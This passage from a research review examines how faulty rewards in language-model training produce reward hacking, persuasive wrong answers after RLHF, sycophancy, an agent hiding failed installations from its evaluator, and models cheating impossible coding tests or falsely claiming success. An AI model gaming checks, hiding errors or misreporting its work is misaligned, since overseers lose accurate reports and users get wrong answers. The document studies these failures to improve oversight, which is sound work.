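Rahman and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's, since both studies used wrong answers from the model itself. However, a model trained with 70 per cent of the answer key wrong can improve and still end up well behind one trained with a clean key. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, so it was capable of solving every one. And some of the answers they counted as wrong may have been right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned. If one in six was, their 30 per cent error rate would be 25 per cent. These differences narrow the disagreement, but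 the studies still leave it unclear how much worse a model does when 20 or 30 per cent of the key is wrong.

Algorithms designed to handle reward errors did not help much. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO with half the answers in the key wrong, and all of them stayed 3.1 to 7.3 per cent behind clean training. One of the five, which corrects the reward for known error rates, failed even when given the true rates. It assumes that errors are random, whereas the errors in a wrong key are tied to particular problems.

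Real judges don't flip rewards at random either. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the Python tests with a 30-billion-parameter model judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of correct programs, but the smaller one also accepted more incorrect ones. They ran the training only once with each judge, and each judge scored a different model's programs, so the comparison can't show exactly which errors harmed training.

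### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues measured the effects of different errors by adding them to the reward one at a time. They used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the correct answer. They trained two models for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. The table shows how often each model answered fresh problems correctly after training.

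| Planted error | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 87.4% | 82.2% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 80.0% | 84.1% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common way of setting out formulas | 93.0% | 85.2% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3% | 69.2% | Plateau |
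| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen was right 20.6 per cent of the time and OLMo 16.2 per cent. So when the checker accepted half of OLMo's wrong answers at random, about seven in ten of the answers it accepted at the start were wrong. Training still raised OLMo's accuracy to 87.4 per cent, because the checker did not reliably reward any particular kind of wrong answer.

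"Delay" may understate some of these results. With random false negatives at 50 per cent, OLMo was 13.5 points behind clean training after 500 steps, and the table doesn't show whether a longer run would have closed the gap. J doesn't fully explain the results, because OLMo did better with random false positives and Qwen did slightly better with random false negatives, even though J was 0.5 for both kinds of error.

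Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which got its answers past the language detector. But if a checker rejects every answer to a whole category of problems, the model has no way around it and can't learn anything from that category.

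Systematic false positives had the opposite effect, because the models learned to trigger them. A checker that accepted close answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all the attempts in each group then earned the same reward, so their advantages were close to zero and learning stalled.

The two trigger words had very different effects, although the checker treated them the same way. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up output. They had no way to run the program, so they were learning a method that could not give the right answer.

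### Predicting the damage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take all the attempts that contain the trigger, work out the advantage each would have had with a perfect checker, and average them. A positive result means that attempts with the trigger tend to be better than average, and a negative one means they tend to be worse. They then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them illustrate the pattern for OLMo:

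| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage did the most damage. The model trained on "reason step by" kept repeating its instructions and never answered. A rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage, "let me verify", did almost no harm, because the model learned to solve the problems without it. Phrases that accompanied good answers spread during training and caused a plateau.

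A developer could not have predicted these outcomes from the checker's error rate. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the checker accepted by allowing them on only one side of the true answer. The checker made fewer mistakes before training, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to aim too high or too low.

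When the trigger "python" worked 80 per cent of the time instead of always, learning was slow but didn't fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the models stopped exploiting it, and training went almost as well as with a clean checker. At that rate, a right answer earned twice as much reward on average as a wrong answer with the trigger.

The same error can also affect models differently. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the error triggered by that word had no effect. But the same model collapsed when the checker accepted near misses, an error that had only caused a plateau in the other models. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, however, showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse as the smaller one. These results all come from one simple task with planted errors, and real checkers can have several faults at once.

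### Errors that nobody planted

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the mistakes in an existing set of tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main question and the method of analysis before seeing the results. Zhang trained a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 MBPP exercises with two sets of tests. One was the original set, with about three tests per exercise, and the other had about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Each set was used for five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same.

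Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. On 292 other exercises, which Zhang scored with the larger test sets, the models trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. The extra reward therefore came with almost no extra ability, but also with little measurable harm. Two other small models gave similar results.

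Zhang decided beforehand to accept any loss below 1.5 points. That standard is loose for these exercises, because training raised scores on them by only about two points. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data can't quite rule out, would be more than a third of that gain.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 accepted programs that had failed the larger test sets. About 48 per cent of them were actually wrong, judged by written rules that a person had approved. The others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit. So part of the 8.37-point difference probably came from the larger test sets rejecting correct programs.

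These false positives were systematic, since the original tests accepted the same wrong program every time. Yet the share of accepted programs that were wrong did not grow during training, even when it was extended to 800 steps. One explanation is that the wrong programs had no simple feature in common. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different from one another. A mistake that passes the tests for one exercise is also unlikely to pass the tests for another, whereas "Certainly" worked on every arithmetic problem. The untrained models were already writing programs with the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models already made without teaching them new ones.

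GRPO could not correct those mistakes, because it gives a correct program and an accepted wrong one in the same group the same advantage. In about 12 per cent of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive signal went to programs that had failed the stricter tests.

A check that took little compute identified, before training, the exercises where training would often accept wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On the exercises this check flagged, 45.9 per cent of the programs accepted during training were false positives, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others.

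### Auditing a sample

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when accepted errors will grow, and whether a developer can stop them. They study a simplified kind of training with no randomness, in which the checker never changes and never rejects a right answer. Let p be the share of attempts that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of all attempts that are right is then

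p(1 − q)

Training pushes p up regardless of q. If p rises from 50 to 60 per cent while q rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the average reward goes up, but the share of right answers falls from 45 to 42 per cent. The share of right answers falls whenever the loss from a rising q outweighs the gain from a rising p.

Two effects determine whether q rises. The first, "hack bias", comes from rewarding accepted errors. The more common they already are among accepted answers, the more strongly training favours them, so their growth can accelerate. The second, "leakage", occurs when the changes that make right answers more likely relative to rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. For example, a model that learns to write complete, confident solutions might get better at solving problems but improve even more at getting wrong solutions accepted. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning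 to solve the problems makes accepted errors less common.

If the same changes to a model make both right programs and accepted wrong ones more likely, both forces are close to zero and q stays level. This would fit Zhang's result, where the wrong programs looked like honest attempts, but neither study tests this explanation.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The record contains the problems, the model's answers and the checker's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were right. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers. These proofs don't rule out a reviewer finding errors by reading and understanding the answers, since that adds information the checker never had.

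Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers and recording whether they are right. The training algorithm then adds a correction that makes accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely. The correction works if it is strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward. They tested this on simple choice problems and on a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell. Auditing only part of the output was enough to reverse the fall in correctness.

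Egashira and colleagues tested a cruder remedy, using the perfect checker on some training steps. When an error had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on one step in ten restored most of the lost performance. The models usually kept using the trigger, but learned to combine it with right answers. When they did, the faulty checker accepted every answer, so they learned only from the accurate steps. But with the "python" error, training still collapsed with one accurate step in ten, and recovered only when every second step was accurate.

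An audit before training can miss a dangerous error. If the error affects one accepted answer in 1,000, a random audit of 100 answers has about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected answer. Once training has spread the error to half of all accepted answers, an audit of ten would almost certainly find it. Developers therefore need to repeat audits during training, early enough that the model hasn't lost the skills they want to keep.

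### Why hard tasks are more exposed

Harder tasks can lower J directly. In Zhou and colleagues' study of model judges, one judge rejected 49 per cent of right answers to the hardest quarter of mathematics problems. If such a judge also accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers, J would be 0.31.

Even if J stays the same, errors account for more of the reward when the model rarely succeeds. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a model that solves 80 per cent of its problems gets about 5 per cent of its rewards for wrong answers, while one that solves 5 per cent gets 81 per cent of its rewards that way. For the second model, 44 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no right answer, so any difference in reward within those groups comes entirely from errors.

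If the errors are random, the developer can compensate with more attempts, which takes more computing time. More attempts don't help against a systematic error, because they give the model more chances to find it and more practice at using it. Systematic errors are also more likely on hard tasks, where evaluators who can't check the substance have to go by features such as length, confidence or familiar reasoning. Unlike the slips in Zhang's exercises, these features can raise the reward on every problem, as "Certainly" did.

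The developer may not notice the damage. In the arithmetic experiments, the faulty checker's reward rose towards its maximum whether the model had reached a plateau or collapsed. Egashira and colleagues could tell the difference because they knew every true answer. On a hard task, the developer may have true answers for only a small sample, or none.

These experiments offer some support for making checkers strict, since planted false negatives mostly delayed learning while systematic false positives could ruin it. But Plesner and colleagues warn that their results don't establish a general preference for strictness, and a strict checker can leave the model with fewer successes to learn from. Suppose a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and makes 16 attempts. If the checker accepts all right answers and no wrong ones, 56 per cent of such groups of attempts contain at least one accepted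 answer. If it also rejects 49 per cent of right answers, only 34 per cent do. A developer can make up for this by having the model make more attempts, provided that the answers the checker still accepts are right.

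## Does training on human approval teach models to look right instead of being right?

The models that learned to write "Certainly" were responding to a fault that researchers had planted in a program, but human evaluators have faults too. If they tend to approve answers that sound authoritative, training on their approval could make a model sound more authoritative without making it right more often. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea and concluded that RLHF had made their models better at misleading people. Other researchers later found problems in the experiment's code that change what it shows.

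### The experiment

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they could reliably check whether the model was right. For question answering, the model received a passage from the QuALITY dataset and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. For programming, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of difficult exercises. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem (34 on average).

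The researchers used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. They trained each model to imitate good examples, then trained it with RLHF, and compared the versions before and after RLHF.

The researchers tried two reward models for question answering, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated evaluators. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to any other. The rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between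 evaluators.

People then judged the trained models' work. The question-answering judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which version of the model they were judging.

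| Effect of RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

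Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators had not become careless. Most of them were affected. Between 71 and 90 per cent, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF.

The wrong outputs lacked many of the usual signs of a mistake. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more relevant to its argument. It also argued more consistently for one answer and used subtler fallacies. The trained programming model wrote more tangled programs and avoided common errors. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on a few tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

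Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold labels. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that faults in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong outputs more convincing.

### What approval is worth after training

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that evaluators approve 90 per cent of the right ones both before and after RLHF. Both figures are assumptions for illustration. If evaluators also approve a fraction a of the wrong answers, the share of approved answers that are right is

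(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × a)

With the false positive rates for the task-specific reward, this share falls from about 69 to 58 per cent, while total approval rises from 66 to 78 per cent. A developer who tracked only approval would therefore think the model had improved.

The 90 per cent figure is generous. If half the answers were right, the error rates in the table imply that evaluators approved only about 55 per cent of right answers before RLHF and 48 per cent after it. The share of approved answers that are right then falls from 57 to 42 per cent, so most approved answers after RLHF are wrong. This second estimate is rough, because Wen and colleagues measured false positives only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

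### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that its code had the reward models score the question-answering model's arguments without access to the story. Without the story, a reward model can score an argument on how plausible it sounds but not on whether it is true.

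The model in training also saw little of the story. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), from an average of about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the cut passages no longer had enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

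They then gave both models the full story and had the model reason before answering. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. With the general reward model, RLHF now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they withheld the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the choice of model or prompt.

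Programming had a milder version of the problem. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but they did not test this.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they left the story out of the reward model's input on purpose, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long text. They add that popular training software often cuts long inputs short. This defence is only partly convincing, because a hurried reader who has the story can still catch some false claims, while a reward model without it can only detect faults in the argument itself. The original paper also presented the set-up as standard practice and did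 not mention that the story was missing.

The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The finding that people approved more wrong answers still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained.

The two sets of results suggest that RLHF's effect depends on whether the reward can track correctness. Training made the model more accurate when the reward model could check the story, and more persuasive when it couldn't. On a hard-to-supervise task, an evaluator may have the whole text but lack the knowledge to check the answer. The original experiment crudely simulates that case, but it is poor evidence about RLHF on tasks that evaluators can judge.

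Some objections would remain even with perfect code. Models with 7 billion parameters are small, and a larger one might earn approval by getting more answers right. Its remaining mistakes might also be harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found with model judges. Evaluators with an hour instead of three minutes would probably catch more errors. And the programming model was trained only on a rule that imitated human approval. But the students wrote their own tests, which were not in the model's training, and still accepted wrong programs, so what the model had learned worked on real people as well as on the rule.

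### Pushing a reward model too far

Even if evaluators judge well, a reward model copies their judgement imperfectly, and training can exploit the difference. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of it with GPT-3-era models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on one of the small models. Throughout, they also scored the answers with the large model and treated its score as the true quality.

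One way to improve answers is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true score of the chosen answer followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output has moved from the original model's. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly that rate declines as d grows. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

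For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing among about 1,400 answers gives the highest true score, 1.25. Choosing among 60,000 gives only 1.16, even though the small reward model gives those answers higher scores. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, d(α − β log d), with its own constants.

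Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the answers at any given distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

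Simple random error can't explain why the true score eventually falls. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a bell curve. When training raises the score, the real share of the gain is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. More optimisation still improves the answers, but more slowly than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors in their reward models must have been of another kind.

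Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the best possible improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning is similar to that for picking the tallest person from a crowd, where a larger crowd usually contains someone taller but each doubling adds less height. The developer learns from comparisons which answers are good, but the number of comparisons needed grows very quickly with the improvement wanted. Letting the model move further from its starting point doesn't help once K exceeds about log M, because the developer can't tell from the data which of the more distant answers are better.

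Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the evaluator. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Under it, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 300,000 raises the possible improvement by only about 35 per cent. In their theory, noisy labels reduce the gains but don't change the shape of the rule.

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

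In all these experiments, the simulated evaluator is right by definition. The curves therefore measure only what a developer loses by training on an imperfect copy of the evaluator's judgement, not the effect of mistakes in that judgement.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators may prefer the wrong behaviour because something is hidden from them, as when the robot hand seemed to grasp an object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem using an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add code to its command to discard any error messages. A failed installation then leaves the log empty, just as if the agent had never tried.

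To illustrate what training would do, suppose that a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one −1 and no attempt 0, and that 40 per cent of attempts succeed. A success always appears in the log. The evaluator thinks an empty log has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a failure, and so scores it −0.1.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average score from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
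| Tries, and leaves errors visible | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tries, and hides errors | −0.2 | +0.34 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.1 |

Not trying is the best choice, but training favours trying and hiding the errors. A more suspicious evaluator, who assumes that every empty log hides a failure, removes the advantage of hiding errors over showing them but also gives −1 to an agent that sensibly does nothing. With these numbers, hiding errors scores at least as well as the alternatives whatever the evaluator believes about empty logs.

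*When Your AIs Deceive You* also describes an opposite failure, in which an agent puts more effort into making its good work visible than the visibility is worth. An evaluator who can't see the work directly may reward this anyway.

### Correcting for what evaluators believed

One response is to treat feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this to the robot hand. If a developer knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the object, the developer can infer from the approval that grasping is good, and reward actual grasping in later training.

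In their theory, an evaluator assigns a value to features of what the AI did, such as "the installation succeeded" or "the installation failed". The total value is found by multiplying each feature's value by how strongly the feature is present, then adding the results. The evaluator's feedback applies the same values to the features they believe are present. A developer who knows those beliefs can work backwards from the feedback to the values, then apply the values to what really happened.

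In the software example, the evaluator gives a score of 1 to a log that shows success, −1 to one that shows an error and −0.1 to an empty one. The developer can work out that a failure is worth −1. If the developer also has a complete record of the agent's commands and their results, they can train the agent with a score of −1 for a hidden failure and 0 for not trying.

This correction depends on knowing the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose no evaluator saw an error message, so the only evidence about failures is the −0.1 for an empty log. A developer who knows that evaluators suspected a hidden failure 10 per cent of the time will calculate that a failure is worth −1. A developer who wrongly thinks the figure was 50 per cent will calculate −0.2. An attempt then appears to be worth 0.28 on average, so training encourages the agent to keep trying.

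Lang and Forré prove that feedback can determine the values completely if evaluators judge a varied enough set of observations. They also show that the developer doesn't need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model allows, and if the feedback still leaves no ambiguity about the values. They suggest building such a model from the concepts that large AI models represent internally, but have not tested the idea.

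Belief modelling seems most promising when there is a record the evaluator hasn't seen. It is harder to use when the evaluator sees everything but can't understand it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof too difficult for the evaluator. The developer may know that the evaluator believed the proof was correct, but still needs a way to check whether it was.

### Asking for feedback later

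Another response is to delay the rating until the evaluator knows how things turned out. A shopper may be delighted when an assistant says that a television has the feature they want, then get it home and find that it doesn't. If they had rated the assistant at the end of the conversation, they would have rewarded a false claim. A rating a week later would depend more on whether the claim was true.

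Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so in 2025 researchers proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before giving feedback. In tests with advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, RLHS produced more helpful models than immediate feedback did. The method suits cases where the consequences are easy to predict but the evaluator doesn't know them yet. It can't reveal a consequence that the simulation leaves out, and perhaps nobody knows what the outcome of a research conclusion should look like.

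### Agreement and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on preferences makes sycophancy more common. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number s sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

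Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 20 per cent of the time. If every agreeing answer earns 1 more reward than every correction, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time at s = 1 and 65 per cent at s = 2. If corrections earn 1 more instead, agreement falls to 8 per cent at s = 1. The same algorithm can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the reward favours.

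The reward can favour agreement even if evaluators sometimes prefer corrections, but it won't necessarily do so just because they choose agreement most of the time. Reward models usually learn from the odds of each choice, so a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. For example, given ten equally common pairs, each with one agreeing answer and one correction, evaluators might choose agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs and the correction 99 per cent of the time in the tenth. They would choose agreement in most comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it would be about −0.1, so the reward would slightly favour corrections. A few obvious mistakes can therefore offset a mild bias towards agreement. Such cases may be rarer on hard tasks, where mistakes are less obvious.

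Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Both sets of answers came from explicit instructions to agree or correct, so a model's ordinary answers might differ.

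Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement. The developer also has to know whether the user's belief is false, because the penalty applies only when it is, so the original difficulty remains for questions that nobody can check.

They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception. Chatbot users who rate their own conversations do both. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main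 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The case shows that sycophancy can get through a large company's pre-release checks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that isolates that effect. Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical of Wen and colleagues' experiment, accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in practice. But they distinguish user feedback from feedback by paid evaluators, who have instructions to follow and less reason to want a flattering answer.

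### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Developers also test finished models on programming tasks that cannot be completed as asked. A model that favours approval over correctness might cheat or pretend to have succeeded, while an honest one would report that it couldn't do the task. The companies publish results from these tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29 per cent.

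These percentages don't show which company's model is more honest, because cheating on a test and lying about the result are different behaviours. They are also weak evidence about ordinary work, where most tasks have a solution.

The tests also do not show that human approval caused the behaviour. A model could learn to cheat tests from RLVR, which rewards it for passing them by any method, without needing to fool a person. It could learn to claim success from evaluators who preferred confident reports, or from the many examples of people announcing that a job is done in its training text. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards and give them all the same impossible tasks. Wen and colleagues' comparison with training on gold labels was a small experiment of this type.

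## Can AI assistance let people judge work they could not judge alone?

The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes to judge a persuasive argument, and nobody told them which claim to check. Confirming one mistake usually takes far less work than searching a whole document for it. Researchers therefore want AI models to search for mistakes and leave people with a question small enough to answer. But people may accept the model's mistakes along with its good advice.

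### Three ways to find one false claim

Imagine an AI model writes a 300-page report concluding that a dam is safe. The report makes 1,000 factual claims, and one of them is false. According to page 212, engineers inspected a relief valve in 2019, but the maintenance log in the appendix shows that they cancelled the visit. An evaluator with one afternoon can't check every claim and would probably approve the report.

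Task decomposition means splitting the work into parts that people can judge. A developer could divide the report into 60 parts of five pages and give each to a different evaluator, who checks its claims against the sources and writes a short summary of what it establishes. Six more people each combine ten of these summaries, and a final evaluator judges the conclusion from the six results. Nobody has to read all 300 pages, and the evaluator who gets page 212 has time to look up the log. The total work is no smaller, so decomposition saves labour only if models do most of the checking and people review a sample. It also works badly when a mistake can be found only by comparing two distant parts, unless the evaluators can consult the rest of the report.

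Some of the parts may be hard to judge too. Deciding whether a 2019 inspection is enough evidence of the valve's condition today takes judgement, unlike checking whether engineers inspected it. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods assume one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. In research, experts may disagree about, say, how far the results of an experiment on one AI model apply to another. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how far research on AI safety meets that condition. Combining the answers is a further problem when their errors are related.

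In an AI critique, a second model reads the whole report and lists its faults. In a 300-page report with 1,000 claims, it might point out that the inspection reported on page 212 was cancelled, according to the log. The evaluator can confirm this by checking two pages. Even if the critic also makes four mistaken complaints, checking all five takes much less time than checking 1,000 claims. But the evaluator has to be able to tell real faults from invented ones, and an empty list may mean only that the critic missed the problem.

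In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one model defends a report and another attacks it before a judge. Suppose the attacker claims that an inspection described in the report never happened. The defender cites a contract that required one every year. The attacker replies that the inspection log records a cancellation, and the judge can settle the matter by reading one line of the log. If each exchange cuts the number of disputed claims to a tenth, three exchanges reduce 1,000 claims to one. The judge's decision is the training reward for both models, which gives the attacker a reason to look for real faults and the defender a reason to avoid them.

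### When nobody can find the flaw

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited abilities can settle very complex questions through debate, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit the limits of an honest opponent. Suppose the dam report relies on a simulation with 1,000 intermediate results, each taking a week to check. The debater attacking the report knows the simulation is wrong because its final answer contradicts the measured water level, but can't tell which step went wrong. If the attacker has to name a step, a guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the judge checks a correct step and sides with the report.

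Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes described it in 2020 after it arose naturally in experiments. One remedy, from 2023, requires the defender to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. This prevents the problem but gives up the main advantage of debate, that most of the argument never has to be written out.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose different rules for debate. A "prover" splits the claim into smaller claims, and an "estimator" gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The debate continues the same way on that smaller claim until it reaches a question a person can answer.

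The estimator no longer has to find the faulty step. If neither model can tell which of the 1,000 results is wrong, the estimator can give many of them fairly low probabilities of being correct, and the prover can't show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. The report then does not win approval. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

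But the new rules also reject some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only with a "stable" argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A chain of 100 independent steps, all of which have to hold, is unstable. If each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the whole chain is 90 per cent likely to be right, but at 99 per cent per step this falls to 37 per cent. An argument from many overlapping tests is more stable, because a little doubt about each test hardly affects the conclusion. A prover needs only one stable argument for a claim, but if none exists, a correct claim loses. In training, that would be a false negative. In the experiments with planted errors, false negatives were usually less harmful than systematic false positives.

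The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. The theorems assume that people answer the small questions at the end correctly, so they don't resolve Bowkis and colleagues' objection that those questions may need difficult judgement.

### How to test whether assistance works

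A test of AI assistance needs gold labels, but people who can already supply them don't seem to need the assistance. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. The test uses a task on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts judge the work with the model's help, and experts who took no part in the judging supply the gold labels. For the dam report, students could use the assistant and dam engineers could mark their verdicts. Researchers can also use hidden answers instead of experts, as Bowman and colleagues did for question answering in 2022.

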